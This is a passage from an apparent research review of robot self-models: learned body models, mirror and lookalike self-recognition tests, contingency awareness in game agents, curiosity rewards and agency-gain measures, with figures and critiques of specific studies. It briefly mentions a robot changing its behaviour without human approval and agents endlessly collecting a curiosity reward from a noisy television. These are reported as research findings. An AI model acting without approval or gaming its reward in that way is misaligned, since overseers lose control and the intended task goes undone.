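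They also found a way to locate damage without a separate parameter for each link. They disconnected a motor, which left one joint stuck at 90°. When the prediction error jumped, a program searched for the joint angles at which the model's predicted body best matched the observed one. The best match had that joint near 90° whatever the command, which identified the dead motor. When they instead attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program attributed the error to a change of shape. Refitting the model took 50 new observations and about eight minutes. The program could choose only between these two explanations, and the researchers did not test cases in which both were true.

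Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Their four-jointed arm moved through its range in steps of 9° while the camera took 12,000 small pictures, 2,000 of which they kept for testing. For each point along a line of sight, the network predicts whether the arm occupies it and whether the camera can see it. Multiplying these two values at each point and adding the products along the line gives one pixel of a predicted silhouette, which training brings closer to the real one. The camera stayed in place, but turning the arm in front of it gives the same views as moving the camera around the arm. The researchers built the rotations of the first two joints into the network so that it could use this equivalence.

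With this model, the arm traced a spiral with its tip and reached targets without hitting obstacles. The researchers then replaced one link with a bent one, and the predicted silhouettes no longer matched the pictures. The mismatch shrank as they retrained the network on sets of 10 to 10,000 new pictures.

A walking robot soon leaves the view of a fixed camera, so Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, mounted a camera on a legged robot with twelve joints. Their network receives five successive images and a proposed command, and predicts how far the robot will move and turn. The robot babbled in simulation for 100,000 steps on each floor texture, and a program limited it to reasonably safe movements. The real robot compared 100 possible commands at a time and carried out the one with the best predicted result.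 It walked forwards and backwards, turned, and coped with a chequered floor that had not appeared in training. After the robot was damaged, the researchers restored its walking by retraining the network on images from the real robot. The network models the effects of commands more than the body, since it predicts the robot's movement but not the shape of its legs.

### Noise, joint axes and fast adaptation

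Most of these experiments took place in tidy laboratories. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, repeated the silhouette method with blurred and noisy pictures, and the method's error rose three- to fivefold. Filters suited to each kind of noise brought the error almost back to normal. The original method also struggled with cluttered backgrounds, because it finds the arm by its colour. In front of leaves, pigeons or ordinary laboratory equipment, the overlap between the area it selected and the real arm was only 15–25% of their combined area. A network trained to separate robot from background raised this to about 70%.

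Even with perfect pictures, a model can reproduce a robot's appearance and still be wrong about its movements. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a model that represents the robot as a cloud of small coloured blobs, learned from ordinary photographs. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, use similar blobs but give each joint an explicit axis, so a person can read the parameters as in the two-joint example. They compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in these axes. The models produced almost equally good pictures, but one misplaced the hand by an average of 34.2 mm and the other by 2.5 mm. The better axes came from moving one joint at a time and measuring the hand directly.

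On a real six-jointed arm, Chen and Tan's learned model did better than the standard model at predicting where the hand would be. Its median error was 6.4 mm, while the standard model was off by 11.7 mm even after calibration. But on the twelve targets that the arm reached with both models, the standard model had the lower median error, 4.8 mm compared with 6.0 mm. The comparison of axes matters more for damage detection, because it means that a robot that checks its model only against pictures may miss a serious error in how it moves.

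Adaptation has also become much faster. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, built a soft robotic wrist from six flexible plastic tubes with lattice walls. Their model predicts the forces on the wrist from its position and a compressed description of the damage. Before any damage occurs, a program prepares 30 damage descriptions. After damage, it finds the weighted mixture of their predictions that best fits new measurements. This takes about a minute of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. The researchers burned one tube and cut another, then had a robot arm slide the wrist along a curved surface. After adapting, the wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path, the same as before the damage, whereas without adaptation it failed before the end.

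The method resembles Bongard's, but it blends the competing candidates instead of choosing between them. Its speed depends on more than six hours of measurements that the researchers had already collected, over two-thirds of them on damaged tubes. To adapt, it also needs a force sensor or an object of known weight as a reference.

### Self-model or system identification?

Lipson has called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though he told Columbia Engineering that it was trivial compared with the human kind. Developers justify the term "self-model" mainly on the grounds that the robot learns the model from its own movements instead of receiving it from an engineer, and that the model is separate from any particular task. Hu and colleagues illustrate the second point with a tennis player who takes up badminton and has to learn new rules, but not how to run or hold a racquet.

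A sceptic can answer that engineers have long fitted mathematical models to the measured inputs and outputs of machines. They call this system identification, and nobody thinks that modelling a crane this way gives it a self. Avtges and colleagues, who build self-models, describe self-modelling as "an extension of classical system identification".

Another objection is that the experimenter usually picks out the robot's body in advance. Hu and colleagues, who liken their robot arm to a person learning from a mirror, painted it black and blue, placed it against a plain background and used a colour filter to remove everything else. The filter identified the arm before training began, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had to discover that the animal in the mirror was themselves. Chen and Tan also supply outlines of the robot and specify which joints connect. These experiments therefore provide no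 evidence of self-identification, which researchers have tested separately with humanoid robots that must find themselves among lookalikes.

The objection about the body is correct, but it does not make the name wrong. "System identification" describes how the robot obtains its model, while "self-model" describes what the model represents and what uses it. These robots use information about their own bodies to choose their movements, which is all the definition requires. A model of a crane on an engineer's laptop does not qualify, because the crane does not use it. If the crane's controller planned its movements with that model, the crane would have a body model too.

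Most of these models don't represent confidence or training. Bongard's robot came closest to representing confidence, since disagreement among its candidate self-models gave some indication of how wrong they were. The correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.43 over 30 runs.

In a 2019 Columbia Engineering release, Lipson and Kwiatkowski warned that self-awareness "implies some loss of control". For a body model, the most obvious risk is that a damaged robot changes its movements without human approval. That could endanger people nearby, but it is a different problem from a system that represents its own training and exploits it.

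### Comparison with a policy trained end to end

Many robots have no separate body model. In end-to-end training, one network learns to turn observations directly into motor commands. Such a network may be adapted to the length of the robot's arm without representing that length. Some theorists argue that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but even if this is true, an engineer would still not know where in the network to find the model.

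An explicit model is much easier to examine than an end-to-end policy, which provides no drawing of the body to check. An engineer can use the model to predict where the elbow will be at given joint angles, and the network of Chen and colleagues can draw the whole predicted body in about 2.4 seconds. After they damaged the robot arm, they could see which part of the drawing no longer matched it.

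An explicit self-model can also help when a robot's body changes. Engineers usually train a humanoid's policy in advance and then freeze it, so its performance can decline as parts wear out (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*). Self-models seem most useful for complicated bodies. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the origins of self-modeling* that the advantage of self-models over direct learning was closely related to a robot's number of degrees of freedom (R² = 0.90).

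Recovery from damage is weak evidence that a robot has a body model. Avtges and colleagues distinguish self-modelling from control adaptation, which adjusts a robot's policy without first modelling its body and can work very well on a well-defined task. A robot that learns to walk with a broken leg might be doing either. To tell which, an experimenter could damage a leg, let the robot practise only walking, and then have it press a button with the damaged leg. If the robot had updated a general body model, it should allow for the damage on its first attempt, but if it had adjusted only its walking, it would probably miss.

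Experimenters could try such a test on robots with explicit body models before relying on it, because these robots are among the few systems that certainly contain what the test is meant to detect.

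## Robots and embodied agents tested with mirrors and lookalikes

Most robots that learn a body model never have to pick out their own body in an image, because their engineers mark it for them. A robot that shares a room with people, or with other robots of the same make, has to identify which body is its own, or it will learn a model of another body. Engineers have given robots this ability, called self-identification, in three main ways. The robot can learn how long its body takes to respond to a command, compare several explanations of a movement, or check how well it can predict what it sees. All three methods rely on contingency, the link between what the robot does and what it then senses, so they can work without the robot first learning what it looks like.

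### Learning the delay between command and movement

Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, used a robot arm with three working joints and six coloured markers, placed in full view of a camera on a tripod. The arm made 500 random movements over about 45 minutes. Whenever a marker started to move, a program recorded the time since the last command. Most of these delays were close to 1.03 seconds, because the arm's controller was slow. Other objects could start moving at any time between commands, so they added a low, flat background to the distribution of delays without shifting its peak.

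After learning the delay, the program treats a movement as contingent if it starts within 25% of that delay, or between 0.78 and 1.29 seconds after a command. It then calculates two ratios for each marker:

necessity = contingent movements ÷ commands

sufficiency = contingent movements ÷ all movements of the marker

A ribbon in front of a fan might move after almost every command, which would give it a high necessity. But it would also move at many other times, so its sufficiency would be low. The program assigns a marker to the robot's own body only if both ratios exceed 0.75. Stoytchev had to refine the necessity ratio because a marker on the shoulder stays still when only the wrist moves. The program therefore calculates necessity separately for each combination of joints, and one high value is enough.

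Stoytchev had only one robot arm, so he made a lookalike by adding flipped footage of it to the video. When the two arms moved independently, the real arm's markers all had a sufficiency above 0.9 and the copy's were all below 0.13. He then made the copy repeat the real arm's movements two-thirds of a second late. A program that had already learned its own delay easily rejected the copy, which always moved too late. But a program that had to learn the delay while the copy was visible settled on 1.36 seconds, between the true delays of the two arms. With the same 25% tolerance, its window would run from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds. The typical delays of both arms fall just inside that window, so the program could no longer tell them apart reliably. Stoytchev considers constant mimicry too unlikely in practice to worry about, but the result shows that the same program can succeed or fail depending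 on whether the lookalike appears after learning or during it.

In a final experiment, a television in the scene showed live video of the arm from a second camera. Three of the six markers on the screen failed at first because they slid off the edge of the picture in some positions. Once the program ignored the periods when a marker was out of sight, five of the six passed. The sixth was hard to track because it was yellow and looked much like the wall behind it on the screen.

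### Comparing three explanations of a movement

A robot can use a delay to judge whether an object moves on cue. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) also gave their robot, Nico, a description of what other things do. Nico's head and arm have the proportions of a one-year-old's. For every object in view, the robot's program compares three explanations: the object is part of Nico ("self"), it is a person or animal ("animate other"), or it is "inanimate" and appears to move only because of camera noise or because somebody dropped it.

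Let mₜ record whether the object moves at time t, and φₜ whether Nico's motors are running. The likelihood of an explanation, L, is the probability it gives to the observed sequence of movement and stillness:

L(self) = P(m₁ | φ₁) × P(m₂ | φ₂) × …

L(inanimate) = P(m₁) × P(m₂) × …

L(other) = Σ P(h) × P(m₁ | h₁) × P(m₂ | h₂) × …

In the third line, h is a possible sequence of the other agent's motor states. Nico cannot observe these states, so the program adds up the results for every possible sequence. It assumes that the other agent's movements depend on its motors just as Nico's do. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each explanation k, where pₖ is its probability beforehand:

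P(k | movements) = pₖ L(k) ÷ [p(self) L(self) + p(other) L(other) + p(inanimate) L(inanimate)].

Gold and Scassellati set the starting probabilities at 0.1 for self, 0.1 for animate other and 0.8 for inanimate. Nico learned most of the other probabilities by watching its arm for four minutes without a mirror. On average, it learned that its arm appears to move 73% of the time when its motors are running and 11% of the time when they are not, and that inanimate objects appear to move 2% of the time.

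Suppose an object stays still for two observations and then moves for two. In case A, Nico's motors are off for the first two observations and on for the last two, so L(self) = 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.42. In case B, the motors are on for the first two and off for the last two, so L(self) = 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.0009. For the other agent, assume a 3% chance of starting to move at each step and an 11% chance of stopping. These two values are invented, but they fit an arm that moves about one second in every five.

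| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood, case A | Probability, case A | Likelihood, case B | Probability, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.1 | 0.4221 | 93% | 0.0009 | 3% |
| Animate other | 0.1 | 0.0268 | 6% | 0.0268 | 87% |
| Inanimate | 0.8 | 0.0004 | 1% | 0.0004 | 10% |

The object behaves identically in both cases. Only the likelihood of "self" changes, because only that explanation depends on Nico's own motors. Nico makes four observations in less than half a second.

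After the four minutes, the researchers froze the learned probabilities and put Nico in front of a mirror. They repeated the whole experiment 20 times. Each time, the program classed the reflected arm as self after one complete movement, and classed Gold as an animate other whether he sat almost still, drank water or juggled. Because the mirror was absent during learning, Nico could not have learned a special response to mirrors.

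Gold and Scassellati acknowledge that this falls short of the mark test given to animals. Nico puts its arm and the arm's reflection into the same class, but it does not connect a place on the reflection with a place on its body, and it has not learned what it looks like. Gold and Scassellati suggest that the mirror test may measure only how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback. Hart and Scassellati later had a robot watch its hand in several positions in a mirror and calculate the mirror's viewpoint, so that it could use reflections to locate things. The robot was using the mirror for spatial reasoning, as a macaque does when it finds food by its reflection.

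### Accumulating prediction error

The robot in Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), *Robot self/other distinction*, predicts where its hand should appear, which is harder than predicting whether something will move. The method comes from active inference, a theory that the brain uses both perception and action to reduce prediction error. An agent can do this by revising its estimate of where its body is, or by moving so that the prediction comes true.

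The robot, a TIAGo with a seven-jointed arm, already had a classifier that could tell whether a movement in the picture suited its motor commands. Placed before a mirror for the first time, it waved its hand left and right with random pauses. Its predictions were poor, which triggered about ten seconds of learning. A network learned to predict the position of the moving patch in the picture from the angles of the robot's joints. The robot then went on waving while the program accumulated evidence. For one coordinate of the hand's position, each observation contributes

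−½ (e²/σ² + ln σ² + ln 2π) + ln c,

where e is the prediction error, σ² is the variance the network expects, and c is the classifier's probability that the movement is contingent. An error of 3σ lowers the total by 4 more than an error of σ does, which makes the observation about 55 times less probable. A few bad surprises are therefore enough to ruin the case for "self".

Lanillos and colleagues ran the experiment ten times in each of ten positions, and the robot recognised itself every time. When it faced a similar robot that waved with different pauses, it could not learn to predict the other hand's movements and correctly classified what it saw as something other than itself. It also did not mistake a person who tried to copy its movements for itself, because even a small lag produced prediction errors. Lanillos and colleagues expect that it would make this mistake with a perfectly synchronised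 copy, and note that people also feel in control of an arm that moves exactly when they command their own. In some trials, the other agent's hand shifted the robot's estimate of its own arm position towards that hand, and the robot made movements that resembled imitation.

Zeng and colleagues had earlier put three identical-looking robots in front of a mirror and had them all move at random. Each robot picked out its own reflection, which it could not have done by appearance.

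### A robot that touches the mark

None of these robots takes the mark test. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) divides that test into three steps. First, the subject has to recognise the reflection as its own, from its movement, its appearance, or both. Second, it has to notice that the mark does not belong on its face. Third, it has to want to investigate the mark and be able to convert a position in the mirror into a reaching movement. It might locate the mark relative to its nose or mouth, or watch its hand in the mirror and steer it towards the mark.

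They then had a small humanoid called Nao touch a coloured sticky note on its own face. The second step is the one they modelled in detail. From 800 pictures of the robot's reflection, a network learned to predict what the face looks like at different head angles. The program subtracts the predicted picture Î from the actual one I and calculates for each pixel

(|I − Î| − μ) ÷ σ²,

where μ is the average prediction error at that pixel and σ² is its variance. To see why the variance matters, take some invented values. If a pixel on the cheek has an average error of 2 and a variance of 1, an error of 15 scores 13. If a pixel on the eye has an average error of 10 and a variance of 25, the same error scores only 0.2. When the researchers left out the variance, many ordinary parts of the face stood out as much as the mark.

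Hoffmann and colleagues largely engineered the third step, reaching for the mark. They moved the Nao robot's head and arm by hand until it reached marks at various places on its face, and a small network learned which joint angles went with each position in the image. They left out the first step by assuming that the robot already knows it is looking at itself. Their method also worked on a second Nao with a very different face, after retraining.

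The Nao's behaviour looks like a pass on video, although its program does not check whether the image moves with the robot. The robot would probably also reach for its own face if a marked but otherwise identical Nao stood opposite. Hoffmann and colleagues raise the same possibility for animals, which might see a marked stranger and check their own faces. A robot laboratory could easily copy the control used with cleaner wrasse, in which a marked neighbour is placed behind a barrier.

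### A humanoid beside a person and beside its double

The most complete system so far identifies the robot and then learns its shape. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a fixed camera facing a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They recorded 25,667 pictures of the real robot with a person in the scene, and made 9,000 simulated pictures of two identical robots. A general-purpose segmentation program extracted the silhouettes of the two bodies in each picture. The learning program was given neither labels showing which silhouette was the robot nor a description of the robot's body.

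The program does know the robot's joint angles and heading when the camera took each picture. One of the two silhouettes must fit those readings, while the silhouettes in a picture from another moment probably don't. Contrastive learning exploits this difference by training networks to give similar outputs for things that belong together and dissimilar outputs for things that don't. One network turns the joint readings into a list of numbers, f, and another does the same for each silhouette. The similarity between the readings and silhouette k is sₖ. The program then mixes the two silhouettes' lists, giving silhouette k the weight

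αₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) ÷ [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)].

If b is the resulting mixture, the training loss for picture i is

−ln [exp(fᵢ·bᵢ/τ′) ÷ Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·bⱼ/τ′)],

where the sum runs over a batch of 32 pictures. The loss is small when the joint readings match their own picture much better than they match the others. The person's silhouette is no help in telling which picture a set of joint readings came from, so training gradually shifts the weight to the robot's silhouette.

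The constant τ controls how decisive this choice is. If two silhouettes have similarities of 0.80 and 0.79, the better one gets about 97% of the weight with τ = 0.003 but only 51% with τ = 0.3. In the ablation experiments, which changed one part of the design at a time, accuracy beside a person fell from 99.69% at τ = 0.003 to 85.82% at 0.03 and 68.84% at 0.3. It fell to 89.74% when the program did not rescale the silhouettes to a standard size, and to 87.65% when it compared each picture with a single other picture instead of the whole batch.

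Chen and colleagues compared the method with "direct fusion", which gives both silhouettes equal weight, and with four vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. These models received the picture and the joint angles and had no special training for the task.

| Method | Correct beside a person | Correct beside an identical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.69% | 99.50% |
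| Direct fusion | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

The researchers describe the vision-language models as performing "at or only marginally above chance", which is 50%. This is wrong for LLaVA when the robot was beside a person, where it beat direct fusion. It also understates several scores of around 60%, which favours the researchers' argument. LLaVA dropped to chance when the robot was beside an identical one, so it had probably recognised the robot by its looks. The other models' low scores beside a person are harder to explain. A model that chose the less human silhouette would be right almost every time, yet GPT-5.5 scored only 43%. Perhaps some of the models misunderstood the question, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about whether they can match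 joint angles to a pose.

The full method might also have recognized the robot by its looks, by learning the shape of a robot's silhouette. The 99.50% result beside an identical robot is therefore the more important one. The researchers also found that the joint readings matched the robot's silhouette from the same moment far better than its silhouette from other moments. Learning only what a robot generally looks like would not explain this difference.

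These results warrant caution. The 99.69% matches the validation score of the best design in the ablation experiments, so the researchers may have chosen the design on the same pictures they used to report its accuracy. The score also varied with the length of the networks' output lists, from 99.69% with 16 numbers to 93.40% with 32 and 98.60% with 64. The identical robots existed only in simulation, where the program paired silhouettes at random from two separate collections. A robot that copied the first one a fraction of a second late would be a harder test, because the method judges each picture by pose and ignores timing, and a close mimic would be in almost the same pose most of the time.

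The researchers then used the chosen silhouettes to train a body model, a network that predicts whether any given point in space lies inside the robot. The predicted and true silhouettes overlapped by 0.902 (the area they share divided by their combined area), the same as when the researchers supplied the correct silhouettes. To test the effect of errors in self-identification, they deliberately swapped some of the silhouettes. The overlap fell to 0.867 with 90% of the silhouettes correct, 0.716 with 70%, and 0.107 with 50%. At 90%, a faint trace of the other body began to appear in the model.

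The robot used this model to bring its hand within 10 cm of a small lamp in 44 of 50 trials, and to reach the lamp through a hole in a board in 10 of 14. It also copied human poses with an average error of 36 mm, but it needed external support because the model contains no physics and cannot keep the robot balanced. The experiment largely answers the objection that experimenters pick out the body for robots that learn body models, although the experimenters still supplied the segmentation program and arranged for every picture to contain the robot and one other body.

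### Mirror benchmarks for agents that have language

Two benchmarks from 2026 give mirror tests to vision-language models that control simulated bodies. These agents receive instructions in words and have read about mirrors, so a pass is little evidence of what an agent without language could learn. The controls are more useful because most of them would work just as well without words.

In *MirrorBench* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues ask an agent to move its hand to a mark on its own body that it can see only in a mirror. The test has four levels, which give progressively less help. At the easiest level, the instructions mention the mirror and explain how to reason about it. At the hardest, they mention neither the mirror nor the fact that the mark is on the agent's body. Across all levels, human players succeeded in every trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 17.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15.5%, and random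 movement in 1.5%. All 18 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are already out of date. The mirror is present in every trial, so the benchmark does not directly test whether a successful agent needed the reflection.

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent uses a mirror to identify its own colour. The agent explores a room from a first-person view, cannot see its own body, and has to go to the cube that matches its body's colour. In the basic version, an unlabelled mirror shows it the colour. Other versions remove the mirror, add a false statement about the agent's colour, put up to six other agents in the room, or partly block the reflection with clutter. Without the mirror, the success rate should fall to chance, and a higher rate indicates a bias or a clue elsewhere in the room. An agent that relies on the mirror should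 ignore the false statement.

In the basic version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90.5% of trials and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71.4%. Gemma 4 26B looked in the mirror every time but succeeded in only 57.1%, and Ministral 3 14B succeeded in 9.5%. Looking in a mirror is therefore not, by itself, good evidence of self-identification. The agents' statements are not much better evidence. In 61.9% of its trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for its body before it had seen the mirror. Ziliotto and colleagues also report that models often gave coherent first-person explanations when the mirror was missing, blocked or contradicted by the text.

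An experimenter could adapt all of these controls for an agent without language. A coloured lamp could replace the false statement. It would match the colour of the agent's body throughout training, then show a different colour in the test. If the agent follows the lamp, it has learned to rely on that cue instead of its reflection.

### Passing because the builder arranged it

Anderson and Gallup object that programming a robot to reproduce features of self-recognition does not show that it has the same mechanism as an animal. Lanillos and colleagues accept that the simplifications in such experiments make it debatable whether robots recognise themselves as chimpanzees do. The problem is worse when a mirror test is used to discover a self-model. If an engineer wrote the steps that lead to a pass, the pass shows only that the program works, which is less than one could learn by reading the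 program.

A pass is therefore evidence of a learned ability only to the extent that the builder did not supply that ability. Hoffmann's Nao learned its face but not that the face was its own. Nico learned how its motors affect what it sees, but Gold and Scassellati gave it the category "self" and the rule for using it. The humanoid worked out for itself which silhouette to follow, but it had been trained to match silhouettes to its own joints. It would be more surprising if a robot trained only to carry boxes among identical robots could pick itself out in the first mirror it saw, because its designers would have given it neither a category for itself nor a reward for recognising its reflection.

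Apart from the rules its builders supplied, Nico's self-model consists of two learned probabilities, 0.73 and 0.11, which were enough for it to tell its reflection from a man juggling. If an unfamiliar agent made the same distinction, an investigator could infer only that it represents something about the effects of its own actions.

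## Prediction tests that separate self-caused from external changes

Nico recognised its own arm by how well its motor commands accounted for each movement. Psychologists explain part of the human sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, in a similar way. According to the comparator model, the brain uses a copy of a motor command to predict the sensory feedback, then compares that prediction with the actual feedback. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the result.

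*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment that supports the model. Blakemore and colleagues had people move one hand while two robotic arms transmitted the movement to the palm of the other. The touch felt more intense the more its timing or position departed from the movement, which suggests that the brain dampens sensations it has predicted. But even in people, the feeling of having caused an outcome depends on more than a match between prediction and sensation. It also changes when they learn afterwards whether they succeeded or failed, even though their movements were almost the same.

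The comparator also can't show that an agent caused a change just by matching prediction to outcome, because an agent can correctly predict changes it didn't cause. For example, a person can predict where a clock's minute hand will be in ten minutes without being the one who moves it. To show that a change is self-caused, a tester has to show that taking the agent's action into account improves the prediction.

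### Finding what the joystick controls

RL researchers used this idea to help agents play video games. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, took the term "contingency awareness" from the study of infants. It means recognising that one's actions affect some parts of what one will observe next and not others. For an Atari game, they defined the contingent region as the set of pixels whose next colour depends on the action:

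C = {(x, y) : colour after action a ≠ colour after action a′, for some a and a′}.

In *Freeway*, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the chicken belongs to this region and the cars do not. An Atari emulator can save and restore a game, so the researchers could return to the same instant and try a different action. Only the action differs between the two trials, so any difference in what follows is strong evidence that the action caused it.

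They used such examples to train a simple classifier that marks the contingent region in blocks of 5 × 5 pixels. Its average accuracy over 51 games was 96.9%, but this overstates its performance, since most of the screen usually doesn't depend on the joystick. Only 40% of the places it marked were contingent, and it found 57% of the contingent places. The researchers blamed the coarse blocks. A second version, which didn't need saved games, learned which pixels tend to change after each action and marked those where the predictions for two actions differed by more than a threshold. Only 22% of the places it marked were contingent, and it found 36% of the contingent places, partly because no single threshold suited every game.

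The researchers assumed the player controls one avatar, the figure that represents the player on screen. They estimated the avatar's location from the contingent region and gave it to an RL agent as an extra input. They then tested the agent on 46 games they had not used for design. With one description of the rest of the screen, adding the location significantly raised the agent's score in 17 games and lowered it in 7. With a different description, it helped in 22 and hurt in 6.

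In the game *Asterix*, the agent's actions also affected the icons that show how many lives remain, which disturbed the tracking until the agent was on its last life. A system can affect things that are not its body, so a model of its effects isn't enough to locate it. In first-person games, large parts of the screen respond to the player, and there may be no avatar to find.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, located the avatar with an inverse model, a network that receives two successive frames and predicts which action came between them. Theirs divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid. Each cell i produces a list of scores for the possible actions, eᵢ, and the network gives the cell a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The predicted probabilities are

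P(action) = softmax(Σ αᵢ eᵢ),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Only some cells contain any trace of the action, so training shifts the weight towards them. The cell with the largest weight serves as the estimate of the avatar's location. It was typically one or two cells off. The error rose when the agent entered an unfamiliar room and fell again as the network learned the room.

Choi and colleagues used the learned location to encourage exploration. The agent received a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it had encountered the same combination of location, room and points collected. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are very rare, a standard agent scored 13 points without the bonus and 6,635 with it. Using the true location from the game's memory instead gave almost the same score, 6,600. In *Private Eye*, however, the agent scored 24,296 with the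 true location and 5,316 with the learned one. A stronger learning algorithm scored 11,618 in *Montezuma's Revenge* with the bonus and 29 without it. The bonus also counted rooms and points, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to the location.

The inverse model had two weaknesses that matter for testing. While the avatar is mid-jump, the joystick does nothing, so the frames contain no evidence of which action the agent chose. Once an agent nearly always chooses the same action, a network can predict that action without finding the avatar.

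### The noisy television

Engineers had already used inverse models in a method called curiosity. When other rewards are rare, they may reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. But an agent could collect this reward forever by watching white noise on a television, because it can't predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to solve it by ignoring changes that have nothing to do with the agent. They distinguished things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things that do neither (such as leaves in the wind). Their program turns each observation s into a list of features φ(s), which it learns by predicting the action from φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁). Leaves are no help in predicting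 the action, so training gives the features no reason to include them. A second network, f, predicts the next features from the present ones and the action. The curiosity reward is its error:

rₜ = (η/2) ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

where η sets the size of the reward.

The researchers tested the method in a three-dimensional maze where the agent had to find a vest. When they covered 40% of the picture with white noise, the agent still learned the task, while one that predicted raw pixels struggled. In a test without noise, where the agent started about 350 steps from the vest, two-thirds of the runs that used learned features succeeded, and none that used raw pixels did. The researchers also wanted the features to include things like the other driver's car, but training them to predict the agent's own action does little to make them represent such things.

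In a larger comparison, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that controllable features beat the features of a fixed random network in only 55% of Atari games, though the controllable features seemed to carry over better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros*. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how the method also failed when the agent had a remote control for the television. Pressing the button changes the picture, so the picture helps to predict the action and the features include it. But the agent still can't predict which picture will come next, so it keeps earning the reward.

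Recent work on the noisy-TV problem relies more on learning progress, rewarding the agent when its predictions improve. The idea dates from 1991, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) both propose such a reward, though the first still calls the problem open. *Curiosity-Critic* uses a world of 30 × 30 cells, half of which show 200 fresh random bits on every visit. The best prediction for each bit is 0.5, so the error in those cells can never fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, and visits bring no lasting progress. Both methods separate what an agent can learn from what it cannot, rather than self-caused changes from external ones. An agent can learn to predict a cloud's steady drift, which is external, but it largely cannot learn to predict the remote-controlled television, even though its own actions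 cause the changes.

### Agency gain

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, proposes a measure that deals with self-causation directly. It needs two predictors that differ only in whether they receive the agent's action. Agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

A = error without the action − error with the action.

Suppose an avatar moves one cell left (−1) or right (+1) at random. Without the action as an input, the best prediction is the average, 0, and the squared error is always 1. With the action as an input, the error is 0, so the gain is 1. If a cloud drifts one cell right at every step, both predictions are always correct and the gain is 0.

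Now suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, always moving left when it sees a red light and right when it sees a green one. The predictor that isn't given the action also receives the light as input, so it can predict where the avatar will go. The gain falls to 0, even though the agent still causes the movement. The table gives these cases and a few others, assuming both predictors are optimal.

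| What changes | Error without action | Error with action | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar, random moves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud, steady drift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avatar, moves fixed by the light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avatar, light decides 90% of moves and a coin 10% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Black-or-white pixel, redrawn at random when the agent presses a button | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Still object that jumps left or right at random when the agent presses a button | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

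In the last two rows, the agent presses the button at random half the time. The pixel works like the remote-controlled television, and its gain is positive because the action at least reveals when the pixel may change. The measure misses the agent's effect on the jumping object. The agent causes the jumps, but the object's average position is the same with or without a press, so knowing about the press does not reduce the squared error. Comparing the whole range of outcomes, as Bellemare and colleagues did for pixels, would detect the effect.

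The red and green lights present a more common problem, because training often makes policies predictable. To avoid it, the tester must randomise at least some of the actions and give the second predictor the action the agent actually carried out. If the tester can save and restore the environment, trying several actions from the same state is even better.

### Cutting the action input

Ye adds a check in which the tester sets the second predictor's action input to zero, while the real action still affects the world, and divides the new error by the old one. Suppose noise in the random avatar's position makes the error with the action 0.1 instead of 0. With the input set to zero, the second predictor predicts no movement and its error rises to 1.1, a ratio of 11. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the predictor did not need the action.

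The check can mislead when actions don't vary. If the avatar always moves right, a predictor without the action can learn to expect this, so the gain is 0. But the predictor that receives the action may have learned to add it to the avatar's position, and then cutting that input still gives a ratio of 11.

This happened in Ye's experiments, which used a recurrent network with 192 units and fewer than 100,000 adjustable numbers. The network carries a state from one step to the next and predicts four wave-like signals. Its action adds to one of them. Ye compared three ways of choosing actions, running each five times. The gain here is a percentage of the error without the action.

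| How the network chose its actions | Gain | Error ratio after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Tried four candidates and took the one on which the predictors disagreed most | 84.1% | 16.6 |
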